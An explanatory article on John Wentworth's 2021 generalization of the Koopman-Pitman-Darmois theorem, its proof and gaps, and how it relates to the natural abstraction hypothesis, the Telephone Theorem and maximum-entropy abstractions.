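# Wentworth's generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem and its reassessment

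## The original theorem and the problem Wentworth faced in 2021

The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois (KPD) theorem is a 1930s result in statistics about summarizing data without losing information. Suppose someone keeps collecting measurements to estimate an unknown quantity. Under the theorem's conditions, a few numbers can replace the growing set of measurements only if the measurements come from an exponential family, a class of probability distributions that share one algebraic form. In 2021 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), extended the theorem to measurements that influence one another. He suspected that the concepts people use to describe the world are low-dimensional summaries that other kinds of mind would also find, and he hoped the theorem would determine their mathematical form. The extended theorem has held up,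 but the argument for applying it to concepts had failed by March 2023.

### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any number, or list of numbers, computed from data. It is sufficient for an unknown parameter if it keeps all the information in the data about that parameter. Ronald Fisher noticed this property in 1920 and named and defined it in 1922, according to the annotated bibliography *Sufficient Statistics*. Under Fisher's definition, the distribution of the data given the statistic does not depend on the parameter. Under the Bayesian definition, updating any prior distribution over the parameter on the statistic must give the same posterior as updating it on the full data. The two definitions agree for parameters of finite dimension, as *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) notes.

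Take measurements from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are both unknown. The joint density of $n$ independent measurements is

$$\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{n/2}}\exp\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}\sum_i x_i-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i x_i^2-\frac{n\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The measurements enter the density only through their sum and their sum of squares. The samples {1, 2, 6} and {0, 4, 5}, for example, both have sum 9 and sum of squares 41. They therefore have the same density at every value of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, and a given prior leads to the same posterior from either. The two sums and the count contain all the information the sample gives about $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$, whether there are three measurements or a million.

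This holds only for someone who already accepts that the data are normal. The blog post *Sufficient statistic paradox* points out that the same few numbers are useless for checking whether a normal distribution fits.

### The theorem and its conditions

An exponential family is a set of distributions of the form

$$p(x\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,h(x)\,e^{f(\theta)\cdot g(x)}.$$

Here $f(\theta)$ and $g(x)$ are vectors of the same fixed length, $h(x)$ does not involve the parameter, and $Z(\theta)$ scales the total probability to 1. Parameter and data meet only in the dot product. For the normal distribution $f=(\mu/\sigma^2,\,-1/(2\sigma^2))$ and $g(x)=(x,x^2)$, the form that Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, tabulates alongside the binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions. (Wentworth's 2021 post on the generalization prints the first component of $f$ with a minus sign.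 It is a slip in an example, and nothing in the post's argument rests on it.)

One direction of the link with sufficiency is easy to prove. Multiplying the densities of $n$ independent measurements adds their exponents, so the part of the product that involves the parameter depends on the data only through $\sum_i g(x_i)$. That sum is a sufficient statistic, and its length is the same for every $n$.

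KPD is the converse, which is harder to prove. It applies when the measurements are independent and identically distributed, the range of possible values is the same for every $\theta$, and the density and the sufficient statistic are reasonably smooth. Under these conditions, if some sufficient statistic has a dimension that stays bounded as the sample grows, the distribution belongs to an exponential family.

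Several people reached this result within about two years. Fisher derived the form in 1934 but attached no special importance to it. Georges Darmois announced the general connection in April 1935, in a note of barely two pages without a proof. Koopman (1936), in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, gave a rigorous treatment, apparently without knowing of Darmois's note, and Pitman published his own in the same year. Gayen and Kumar (2022), in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem*, therefore prefer the longer name "Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman theorem".

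The theorem is false without its smoothness condition. One can pack two real numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.987 become 0.192837. The packing is reversible and works for any number of measurements, so a single number would be a sufficient statistic for every distribution. The theorem has to exclude such encodings for "dimension" to be meaningful. Koopman assumed continuous statistics and an analytic density (one that a power series describes around each point). *Sampling From A Manifold* (2012) requires the statistic to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any small region there is a limit to how fast its value can change. *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (1960) relaxes some of the original restrictions to cover parameters or observations that take only discrete values, though it still needs a solubility condition.

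The fixed range matters just as much. A sample of $n$ measurements from a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to an unknown $\theta$ has density $\theta^{-n}$ if $\theta$ exceeds the largest measurement and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore a sufficient statistic, so {1, 2, 6} and {3, 5, 6} carry the same information about $\theta$. This summary is a single number for any sample size, yet the uniform distributions do not form an exponential family. An exponential is never zero, so all members of an exponential family allow the same values of $x$, whereas here a measurement of 6 is possible when $\theta$ is 7 and impossible when $\theta$ is 5. *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (Cavalcante and Patriota, 2026) proves the corresponding result when the lower end of the range is unknown and the minimum is the summary.

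Pitman discussed such moving ranges in 1936, but the condition is easy to omit. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) observes that Jeffreys left it out of his *Theory of Probability*. Wentworth also left it out of his 2021 post, and a reader supplied it in the comments.

The Cauchy distribution with unknown centre $\theta$ is the standard example of a distribution that meets every condition but lacks the exponential form. Its density, $1/(\pi(1+(x-\theta)^2))$, looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. The samples {1, 2, 6} and {0, 4, 5}, which were indistinguishable under the normal model, are equally likely if the Cauchy centre is 3. If the centre is 0, the first is about 1.19 times as likely as the second. The samples therefore favour different centres, a difference that the sum and sum of squares do not capture.

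Cavalcante and Patriota show that the smallest sufficient statistic for Cauchy data is the entire sample in sorted order, so no other summary avoids the problem. Apart from a constant factor, the reciprocal of the joint density is a polynomial in $\theta$ with complex roots $x_j\pm i$, one pair for each measurement. Two samples that carry the same information must have proportional polynomials and therefore the same roots. Since the roots determine every measurement, only the order in which the measurements arrived can be discarded.

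*Sufficient statistic paradox* quotes the statistician Persi Diaconis, who found the theorem troubling. Statistics is supposed to reduce masses of data to a few numbers, and KPD seems to allow that only if nature follows "highly specialized laws which no one really believes". He saw two ways to resolve this. The summary could grow with the data, or it could keep nearly all of the information instead of all of it. Wentworth, who had independent reasons to think that the world is full of small summaries, instead took the theorem as a clue to what the world's distributions look like.

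### Natural abstractions

Those reasons concern large systems with interacting parts, and two ideas are needed to describe them. A Bayes net is a directed graph without cycles, with a random variable at each node and arrows showing direct influence. Each variable's distribution depends directly only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, so the joint distribution is a product of small factors:

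$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}).$$

A Markov blanket for one part of a system is a set of variables whose values, once known, make that part independent of everything else. For a single variable, the blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. In a chain where $x_1$ influences $x_2$, $x_2$ influences $x_3$ and so on, the blanket of $x_3$ is $x_2$ and $x_4$. For a whole region of a net, the variables along its boundary form the blanket.

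*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021), posted on the forum LessWrong on 6 April, describes the idea that the theorem would later serve. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the information about most physical systems that matters far away fits into a summary of much lower dimension than the system itself. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of jostling atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. For balls bouncing without friction in a box, the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box are enough. The hypothesis also holds that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

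The hypothesis matters for AI alignment because people care about trees and other people, not about particle positions. Anyone who wants an AI system to respect human values therefore needs a way to specify such concepts in terms the system shares. If the hypothesis is true, much of this problem goes away.

Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim and gave himself six months, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, to work towards testing it. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he proposed to simulate a realistic system in detail, compute what information travels far, and check whether that information is small and whether a person would recognize it. He would then train learning systems on the simulation and look for the same summaries inside them. His eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would take in an environment and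 return its abstractions in a standard format.

Wentworth faced two computational obstacles, which can be illustrated with a wooden chair. The first is writing down the distribution of the states of the patches of wood in the seat, given the states of the patches in one leg. This takes exponential space, because the table lists a probability for every combination of patch states, and the number of combinations is the number of states per patch raised to the power of the number of patches. With only two states per patch and 300 patches, the table has about $10^{90}$ entries. The second obstacle is calculating those entries, which requires adding up probabilities over every possible state of all the wood in between. In general that task is #P-complete. #P problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether a solution exists, as in NP problems, and probably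 harder. #P-completeness describes the worst case, and Wentworth did not take it to rule out heuristics that work on typical systems.

### From linear approximation to exponential families

Wentworth began with a case that is easy to calculate. For *Computing Natural Abstractions*, also from April 2021, he built a random Bayes net of 50,000 variables laid out on a plane, each a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise. In this kind of net, the covariance matrix between two groups of variables captures all the dependence between them, and its rank is the number of variables a summary needs. Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables and computed the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its separate components. They fell from roughly 600,000 to 122 to 0.19 and then towards zero. He judged that at most seven were real, and probably only three,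 and treated the rest as numerical error. The drop is steep wherever the cut-off is placed.

When Wentworth replaced one of the two neighbourhoods with a third, the two leading components of the summary barely changed (correlations of about 0.996). As he enlarged a neighbourhood, its boundary grew but the summary did not, so the summary was not simply the Markov blanket.

This result was encouraging, and Wentworth planned to extend it to more realistic systems by approximating them as linear, piece by piece. The plan failed because of chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow until they dominate its later behaviour. Wentworth could not set chaos aside as a special case, because he thought it was a large part of why abstractions exist. In the box of bouncing balls, chaos destroys the information about individual positions but not about the total energy. A method for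 finding abstractions has to work out which information chaos destroys.

A linear approximation describes a system only in a small region around one state, so it cannot show whether the system loses information about its starting state. For example, suppose one rule doubles a number at every step, and another doubles it and then drops the whole-number part, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Both rules have slope 2 away from the second rule's jumps, so a linear approximation cannot distinguish them. Yet halving always recovers the starting number under the first rule, while each step of the second permanently erases the leading binary digit. The digit is lost because the second rule folds numbers back into the interval from 0 to 1, which happens on the scale of the whole interval. Wentworth made the same point about trajectories in the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*: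 a chaotic system keeps returning close to earlier states through large loops, and someone who examines only a small box can measure how fast trajectories separate but never sees the loops.

He therefore turned to statistical mechanics, where physicists already summarize chaotic systems successfully. They describe a gas in equilibrium by its conserved quantities and the distribution with the most uncertainty about everything else. Strimmer gives a short proof that, among all distributions with given average values of $g(x)$, the one with maximum entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty) belongs to an exponential family. For a gas at a fixed temperature, $g$ is the energy and $f$ is $-1/(kT)$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Boltzmann and Gibbs used such distributions decades before statisticians named them.

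The conserved quantities led Wentworth to a separate result, the Telephone Theorem, while the exponential families led him to KPD. If distant chunks of the world are independent given a small summary, and if small summaries require the exponential form, then those chunks should follow exponential families. A computer could then store and search for a few functions, the components of $f$ and $g$, instead of an impossibly large table.

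The theorem of the 1930s could not support that step because it covers only repeated, independent draws from a single distribution, and the patches of wood in a chair are neither independent nor alike. Wentworth spent a couple of months analyzing the proof to find out how much of it depended on those assumptions.

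## What the generalized theorem says and how it is proved

Wentworth published the result on 15 July 2021 in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*. A companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, contains most of the mathematics. The generalized theorem (gKPD) still assumes a sufficient statistic made of a few numbers, but it replaces the assumption of independent, identically distributed data with the weaker assumption that each variable interacts directly with few others. Its conclusion is also weaker, because a limited number of variables, which Wentworth calls exception variables, may depart from the exponential form.

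### Independent variables of different kinds

The simplest version covers measurements that are independent but not alike. Wentworth's example is a group of scientists who estimate the same physical constants from many different experiments. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be continuous variables, one number each, that are independent once $\theta$ is known. If a $D$-dimensional sufficient statistic exists, there is a set $E$ of at most $D$ exception variables such that

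$$P(x\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\,e^{f(\theta)\cdot\sum_{i\notin E}g_i(x_i)}\prod_{i\notin E}P(x_i\mid\theta_0)\prod_{i\in E}P(x_i\mid\theta).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is an arbitrary reference value of the parameter, so the factors $P(x_i\mid\theta_0)$ do not involve $\theta$ and correspond to $h(x)$ in the original theorem. The vectors $f$ and $g_i$ have at most $D$ components. The vector $g_i$ can differ between variables, but $f$ is the same for all variables.

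Suppose that $m$ instruments measure $\theta$ with normal errors of variance 1, and one more instrument has Cauchy errors. Call the normal readings $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and the Cauchy reading $y$. With $\theta_0=0$, the log of the likelihood ratio is

$$\ln\frac{P(x,y\mid\theta)}{P(x,y\mid 0)}=\theta\sum_i x_i-\frac{m\theta^2}{2}+\ln\frac{1+y^2}{1+(y-\theta)^2}.$$

The summary consists of two numbers: the sum of the normal readings and the Cauchy reading $y$, the exception, which has to be kept as it is. A million more normal readings would not lengthen the summary, but a second Cauchy reading would add a third number.

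### Variables that influence one another

The Bayes net version is the most general of the three. It suits estimating the parameters of a complicated physical system from a single run, where every part may affect every other indirectly. The formula is the same, except that each factor is $P(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\theta)$ and each $g_i$ can depend on the parents of $x_i$ as well as on $x_i$.

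A simple case is the chain $x_t=a\,x_{t-1}+\text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with variance 1, the first value is given and $a$ is the unknown parameter. Comparing each value of $a$ with $a=0$ gives

$$\ln\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid 0)}=a\sum_t x_t x_{t-1}-\frac{a^2}{2}\sum_t x_{t-1}^2.$$

Although the variables depend on one another, two sums are enough for a chain of any length. For the series 1, 2, 1, the sums are 4 and 5. At $a=0.5$ the log ratio is $2-0.625=1.375$, so the series is about four times as likely as at $a=0$. The series 2, 1, 2 has the same two sums, so it carries the same information about $a$. In the theorem's notation, $f(a)=(a,-a^2/2)$ and $g_t=(x_tx_{t-1},\,x_{t-1}^2)$, and there are no exceptions.

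When a net does have exceptions, they come in neighbourhoods. Each of up to $D$ variables brings its Markov blanket with it, along with the children of the variables in the blanket. If no blanket has more than $k$ variables, Wentworth puts the number of exceptions below $k^2D$. (This is a rough count, since a neighbourhood in a branching tree can contain $k^2+1$ variables.)

He illustrates this with a circuit of NAND gates, the logic gates from which any computer can be built. Each gate has two inputs and feeds two other gates, so its blanket has six members: two parents, two children and the other parent of each child. With $k=6$ and $D=10$, the formula allows fewer than 360 exceptions. That is less than 0.4% of a system of 100,000 variables, and nearly all the rest must take the exponential form. In a system of 300 variables, every variable could be an exception, so the formula gives no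 constraint. The formula is often loose. For the NAND wiring, a direct count gives at most 15 variables per neighbourhood, not 36.

The net's sparsity therefore matters as well as its size. If one variable is directly connected to most of the others, its neighbourhood can include nearly the whole system, and the theorem is then vacuous however many variables there are.

### Identical variables

If the variables are independent and identically distributed and $D$ is smaller than $n$, symmetry removes the exceptions. At least one variable, say $x_1$, is then not an exception. Swapping $x_1$ with an exception leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the exception must have the exponential form too. The same swap shows that all the functions $g_i$ can be taken to be equal.

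This is the original theorem in a slightly stronger form. The usual statement concerns a summary whose size stays bounded as the sample grows indefinitely. Wentworth's version applies to a single finite sample, so a smooth two-number summary of three measurements implies an exponential family. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, had already proved the case of a one-number summary for any sample of two or more, assuming only that the statistic is locally Lipschitz.

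Wentworth expected the same device to work for other symmetries, such as a Markov chain that follows one rule at every step or a program that calls itself. He did not prove a theorem for those cases.

### From a posterior to a sum of local terms

The proof begins with the posterior distribution of $\theta$, which is a minimal sufficient statistic because it is sufficient and can be calculated from any other sufficient statistic. So if some list of $D$ numbers $G(x)$ is sufficient, the posterior must be a function of $G(x)$.

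Bayes' rule divides by a normalizer that depends on all the data, which makes the posterior hard to split into parts. Wentworth removes the normalizer by dividing the probability of each $\theta$ by the probability of a reference value $\theta_0$. He explained this to a reader using a six-sided die. Instead of listing the six probabilities, we can list each face's probability divided by the probability of a five. When we update on evidence about the roll, the normalizer is the same for every face, so it cancels from the ratios.

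The next steps are to take logarithms and subtract the part that comes from the prior, which does not depend on the data. What remains is the log-likelihood ratio, regarded as a list $L(x)$ with one entry for every value of $\theta$. Because the distribution is a product of small factors, the list is a sum of local terms:

$$L(x)=\sum_i \ell_i(x_i,x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}),\qquad \ell_i=\left(\theta\mapsto\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\theta)}{P(x_i\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)},\theta_0)}\right).$$

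The rest of the argument does not involve probability. The remaining question is when a sum of local terms can be calculated from only $D$ numbers, that is, when $F(G(x))=\sum_i\ell_i$ has a solution. Wentworth calls this equation the Additive Summary Equation.

### How a sum passes through a few numbers

Assume that $F$ and $G$ are differentiable. A small change in one variable $x_j$ moves $L$ in some direction, which is again a list with one entry per value of $\theta$. By the chain rule, the matrix of all these directions is the product of a matrix with $D$ columns and a matrix with $D$ rows, so the directions at any point span at most $D$ dimensions.

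A normal reading moves $L$ in the direction $\theta$ whatever its value, so any number of normal readings can share one dimension. The direction for a Cauchy reading changes with its value $y$. At $y=0$ it is $2\theta/(1+\theta^2)$, and elsewhere it has a different shape as a function of $\theta$. Each Cauchy reading therefore needs its own dimension, and a summary with $D$ numbers has room for at most $D$ such variables.

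To prove this in general, Wentworth takes a point $x^0$ at which the directions span as many dimensions as possible, and picks a set $B$ of at most $D$ variables whose directions span the same space. When the variables are independent, the direction for each depends only on its own value, so holding $B$ fixed also fixes the span. As the other variables change, their directions must stay within this span, because leaving it would add a dimension and $x^0$ already has the maximum. The other variables can therefore only move $L$ within one fixed space of at most $D$ dimensions. A basis for that space gives $f(\theta)$, the coordinates give $\sum_i g_i(x_i)$, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

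The argument does not restrict the variables in $B$, so they are the exceptions. It can list more exceptions than necessary. In the instrument example, $B$ contains the Cauchy reading and one of the normal readings, although that normal reading fits the exponential form.

In a Bayes net, Wentworth has to freeze the Markov blanket of $x_j$ as well as $B$, because the direction for $x_j$ depends on every factor that contains $x_j$, and those factors involve the whole blanket. The argument then doesn't cover any factor that contains a frozen variable, so the exceptions include the children of the frozen variables as well as the frozen variables themselves. In a chain, choosing $x_5$ means freezing $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_6$, and the exceptions are $x_4$ to $x_7$.

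The last step needs repair when variables interact. Wentworth keeps the factors that contain both frozen and free variables unchanged as exceptions, and assumes that the remaining factors satisfy the $D$-dimensional limit by themselves. The argument establishes only that the two groups together satisfy it, and their dependence on $\theta$ can cancel. For example, let the last variable of a long chain be a Cauchy measurement of $\theta$, and let each earlier variable equal the next one plus normal noise. The last variable is then a one-number sufficient statistic. But this Markov chain can also be factored from first to last, which puts $\theta$ in every conditional distribution, and no small set of exceptions leaves the other factors in exponential form.

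The theorem can be repaired by letting each exceptional factor be any positive function of $\theta$ and the variables in the original factor. The limit on the number of exceptions stays the same. In the example, $\theta$ now appears only in a function of the last variable. The versions for independent and identical variables need no repair, because each of their factors contains at most one variable.

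### Conditions and gaps

Commenters on the 2021 post raised several limitations. One was that it omitted the fixed-range condition, and Wentworth agreed ("Good catch, thanks"). The proof relies on this condition when taking logarithms, because a measurement that is impossible at some $\theta$ would give the logarithm of zero.

Another reader raised the problem of packing many numbers into one. Wentworth replied that he had assumed differentiability, and that the assumption was hidden in the companion post. He thought it could be weakened somewhat. For identically distributed variables, Hipp's theorem does not require a one-number summary to be differentiable, but Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, showed that continuity alone is not always enough. When the densities are only Lipschitz, a continuous minimal sufficient statistic can discard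 more than the order of the measurements without the family being exponential.

In the original theorem, the summary is $\sum_i g(x_i)$. In a third exchange, a reader asked whether the corresponding sum is sufficient in the independent version, and Wentworth confirmed that in general it is not, because it omits the exceptional variables. Adding those variables makes the summary sufficient, but it can then have up to $2D$ entries. A $D$-number summary therefore implies the formula, but the formula guarantees only a $2D$-number summary. Wentworth thought the difference unimportant when $n$ is much larger than $D$.

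In *The Additive Summary Equation* he had already noted that this gap can be closed. For independent variables, the number of exceptions plus the dimension of the exponential part need not exceed $D$. In the instruments example, there is one exception and the exponential part has dimension one, for a total of two. He left the proof to the reader, but the result can be proved with Rado's theorem, a combinatorial result about choosing independent vectors from several sets. In a Bayes net the gap is wider, because the summary must also include the parents that appear in the exceptional factors.

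The last question was about summaries that grow slowly, for example as the logarithm of the amount of data. Wentworth answered that the theorems apply whenever the summary is smaller than the data, and that logarithmic growth is not special. In his example, someone estimates the parameters of a car by measuring its wheels, axle, gears, cylinders and so on. Occasionally a measurement supplies a new kind of information and the summary needs another component, but this happens less and less often.

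The summary in the car example can grow slowly only because the car's measurements differ in kind. When the measurements are all of the same kind, a smooth summary can be shorter than the data at even one sample size only if the distributions form an exponential family, and a summary of that same length then works at every larger size. The shortest smooth summary therefore either stops growing or is as long as the data. Diaconis saw a summary that grows with the data as one of two escapes, but for measurements of the same kind such a summary is no shorter than the data unless it is allowed to be unsmooth. In the Bayes net version, it is not enough for the summary to be shorter than the data, because the exceptional neighbourhoods must also leave most of the net uncovered.

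Wentworth's other way out was to keep nearly all of the information. In the 2021 post, he wrote that the methods of proof are "smooth", so systems with approximate summaries and approximately sparse nets should approximately fit the exponential form. He gave no proof and no estimate of the error. The exact proof uses derivatives, and two functions can stay extremely close together while their derivatives differ greatly. A good approximate summary therefore does not by itself limit the directions in which $L$ can move, and an approximate theorem would need a further assumption or another method. Most physical applications would depend on the approximate version, because exact summaries are rare outside textbook models.

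### Lang's formalization

Leon Lang wrote a formal proof of gKPD for *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's research by Lang, Erik Jenner and Lawrence Chan. The review includes what it calls an almost formal version of the theorem, and the full proof is in a separate PDF, according to the review's appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*.

Lang starts from any distribution that splits into positive local factors,

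$$P(x\mid\theta)=\prod_{i\in I}\psi_i(x_{N_i}\mid\theta),$$

where $N_i$ is the small group of variables in factor $i$. In a Bayes net there is one factor per variable, and $N_i$ consists of the variable and its parents. The factors need not be conditional probabilities, however, so the theorem also covers Markov random fields. These are networks with undirected links, in which each variable is independent of the rest once its immediate neighbours are known. A theorem of Hammersley and Clifford provides the factors, one for each largest possible group of variables that are all linked to one another. Such networks suit a material whose neighbouring patches affect each other equally, with no natural direction for the arrows. Wentworth had not written this case down, but it follows easily from his method.

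Requiring the factors to be positive also imposes the fixed-range condition that the 2021 post left out. The conclusion again consists of an exponential of a dot product, a function $h$ that does not involve $\theta$, and a small set of exceptional factors. Lang's printed statement keeps those exceptional factors in their original form, so the chain that ends in a Cauchy measurement is also a counterexample to it, and the same repair applies. The review describes the proof as complete except for some regularity conditions that still need clarifying.

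## From the theorem to a claim about abstractions, 2021 to 2022

gKPD describes how data depend on an unknown parameter. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about how one part of the world depends on another part far away, and it isn't obvious which part should be the parameter and which the data. Wentworth nevertheless wrote in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* that he now expected most abstractions to fit the exponential form, apart from some exceptions. He left the reasons to future posts, and it took him until May 2022 to set them out.

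### Parameters and distant places

The most direct translation doesn't work. Suppose $\theta$ is the state of one leg of the wooden chair. If the data are the state of the rest of the chair, the net stays sparse, but the wood touching the leg reveals far more about it than a small summary can hold. If the data are only the state of a distant part of the seat, a small summary may be enough, but we then have to sum over the states of the wood in between. This generally makes all the variables along the edge of the distant part depend directly on one another. The leg then influences the data only through one factor that covers the entire edge, and gKPD doesn't restrict a single large factor.

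A reader raised the mismatch in the comments on Wentworth's next result, the Telephone Theorem. The reader wrote that KPD is about estimating a model's parameters from samples, whereas Wentworth wanted to estimate one part of a sample from another. Wentworth replied that if long-range correlations are low-dimensional, gKPD implies that the whole distribution has the exponential form, apart from a few exceptional variables. The theorem does not establish that the correlations are low-dimensional, so he was looking for simple, common conditions that would. Perhaps only a few quantities stay constant over long distances, or perhaps a system that carries a lot of information in one direction has little capacity left for the others.

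The reader then asked whether the idea was that agents might as well reason only with exponential models. Wentworth's claim was instead about the world. He thought exponential families were a universal property of information at a distance in large complex systems, so anyone could use them there without loss of generality. "That's what I hope to show, anyway," he added. He still had not said what would serve as the parameter.

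In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth acknowledged that there was more than one way to map the theorem's variables onto abstractions and that he was not sure which was right. He described his couple of months on gKPD as "fairly tedious mathematical legwork" and advised readers to skip the post "unless you want dense math". The result that excited him was the Telephone Theorem. He had found part of it before those months but dropped it as a dead end because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later, while staring at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he saw that it applied to probabilistic systems too.

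### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is named after the game in which people pass a whispered message down a line. In one of his examples, a thermometer some distance from a toaster measures the toaster's temperature through the air. Each layer of air around the toaster is a Markov blanket, so information about the toaster must pass through that layer to reach the next.

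Call the toaster's state $X$ and the layers $M_1, M_2, \dots$ The mutual information between $X$ and $M_n$, which measures how much the layer reveals about the toaster, can never rise from one layer to the next. It cannot fall below zero either, so it approaches a limit, and near that limit each step loses almost nothing. Two successive layers hold exactly the same information about $X$ only if some quantity calculated from one always equals a quantity calculated from the other:

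$$f_n(M_n)=f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}).$$

Any information that such a quantity does not carry disappears in the long run. The layers can also be moments in time, as in the box of bouncing balls, where only information about the energy, the number of balls and the volume lasts.

The equality need only hold in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every cut. Errors accumulate along any single line of copies, but the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next. By the tenth generation, which has 1,024 strings, the change has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/32$. After any number of generations, the average still matches the original length to within about $\sigma$.

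Lawrence Chan wrote a formal proof of the theorem for *Natural Abstractions*, and Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact version for variables with finitely many values. The quantity the proof supplies is the conditional distribution of $X$ given the layer. This is less convenient than a temperature because it can be very complicated, and the theorem sets no limit on its dimension. One reader found the mathematics "pretty tautological" for this reason, and thought Wentworth really wanted to replace the conditional distribution with something like an average, a pressure or a volume.

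In statistical mechanics, physicists describe systems in equilibrium with Gibbs's ensembles, which are exponential families with the conserved quantities in the exponent. Those ensembles cover information that survives over time, whereas the Telephone Theorem covers information that survives in any direction. Wentworth guessed from this that the theorem's conserved quantities are also the features of an exponential family, meaning the functions $g$ in the exponent. In the September update he sketched a general form, in which a reference distribution with no long-range dependence is multiplied by an exponential that accounts for all such dependence. He had rough arguments from gKPD under extra assumptions, but no general proof.

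### The maxent form

By 18 May 2022, when he posted *Maxent and Abstractions*, the guess had become a precise conjecture. ("Maxent" is short for maximum entropy.) Let $X^L$ be the low-level state of a system, described by a Bayes net, and $X^H$ its high-level abstractions. The conjecture is that

$$P(x^L\mid x^H)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(x^L)\,e^{\lambda(x^H)\cdot\sum_i f_i(x^L_i,\,x^L_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})}.$$

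Each $f_i$ depends only on one variable and its parents, so the features are sums of local terms. The abstraction affects the distribution only through $\lambda$, a short list of weights. This distribution departs least from the prior $P(x^L)$ among all those that give the features the right average values.

For example, suppose the prior is 300 fair coins and the only constraint is that 75% of them land heads on average. The solution multiplies the probability of each sequence by 3 for every head, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the distribution of 300 independent coins that each land heads with probability 3/4. One feature (the number of heads) and one weight ($\lambda=\ln 3$) describe a distribution over $2^{300}$ sequences.

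Wentworth wrote that he did not yet have a "fully-satisfying general argument" for the conjecture, but offered two partial ones. He sounded more confident in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview published five days later, where he concluded that "we should be using exponential family distributions for abstraction". He also described a puzzle to the host, Daniel Filan. The distributions that keep turning up in practice maximize entropy subject to fixed averages, though many other kinds of constraint are conceivable. By KPD, these are also the distributions with small summaries. Wentworth thought this drew attention to the puzzle but did not solve it.

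### The mixing argument

One of the partial arguments starts from the Telephone Theorem. Someone who sees only layer $M_{n+1}$ is unsure what layer $M_n$ was, so their distribution for $X$ is an average over the possibilities:

$$P(x\mid m_{n+1})=\sum_{m_n}P(x\mid m_n)\,P(m_n\mid m_{n+1}).$$

A mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its components do on average, so uncertainty about $X$ tends to grow from layer to layer. Mixing can leave some expected values $E[f(X)\mid M_n]$ unchanged, but Wentworth expected it to remove all other information about $X$. The limit would then be the maximum-entropy distribution with those expected values, which has the exponential form.

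He called this argument "hand-wavy", but wrote that the result was easy to verify by computer on small systems and that he had done so. The post gives no details. Any family of distributions that give positive probability to all $k$ values of a variable can be reproduced with $k-1$ features, so a test on a small system is informative only if fewer features are enough.

The argument's weak point is the expectation that entropy keeps growing until only a few expected values constrain it. Suppose the first layer contains a reading of $X$ with Cauchy noise, and every later layer copies that reading exactly. A single number then carries all the surviving information about $X$, but no mixing occurs after the first layer. The possible distributions for $X$, one for each reading, do not fit the exponential form with any finite list of features, and allowing an unlimited list would make the form no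 restriction at all.

Wentworth's own main objection was that the layers run in a single direction, so the argument cannot show that the features are sums of spatially local terms. To show this, he turned to a different definition of abstraction.

### Resampling

In February 2022, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth proposed that an abstraction is information a system holds in many places at once. For example, any small patch of a gear is enough to determine the gear's rotation speed, so someone who lost the data for one patch could recover the speed from the others. To find such information, he starts with a value for every variable, picks one variable at random, replaces its value with a new one drawn from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. The abstraction is the information about the starting state that remains in the final state. This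 procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for sampling from complicated distributions.

His smallest example is a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, each can restore the other, and the original result is never lost. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, errors accumulate, and after five rounds of redrawing both, the coin matches its original value only about 55% of the time.

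Larger systems retain information for longer. If we measure a stick $n$ times, each with error $\sigma$, and then alternately redraw the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length, the average measurement drifts by about $\sigma\sqrt{2T/n}$ over $T$ rounds. With a million measurements, it moves only $0.14\sigma$ in 10,000 rounds, but after several million rounds the original length is lost. In any finite system where every combination of values is possible, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting values. Wentworth therefore worked with infinitely many variables, but then what survives depends on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. He said he would mostly ignore this difficulty and hope that a mathematician would resolve it later.

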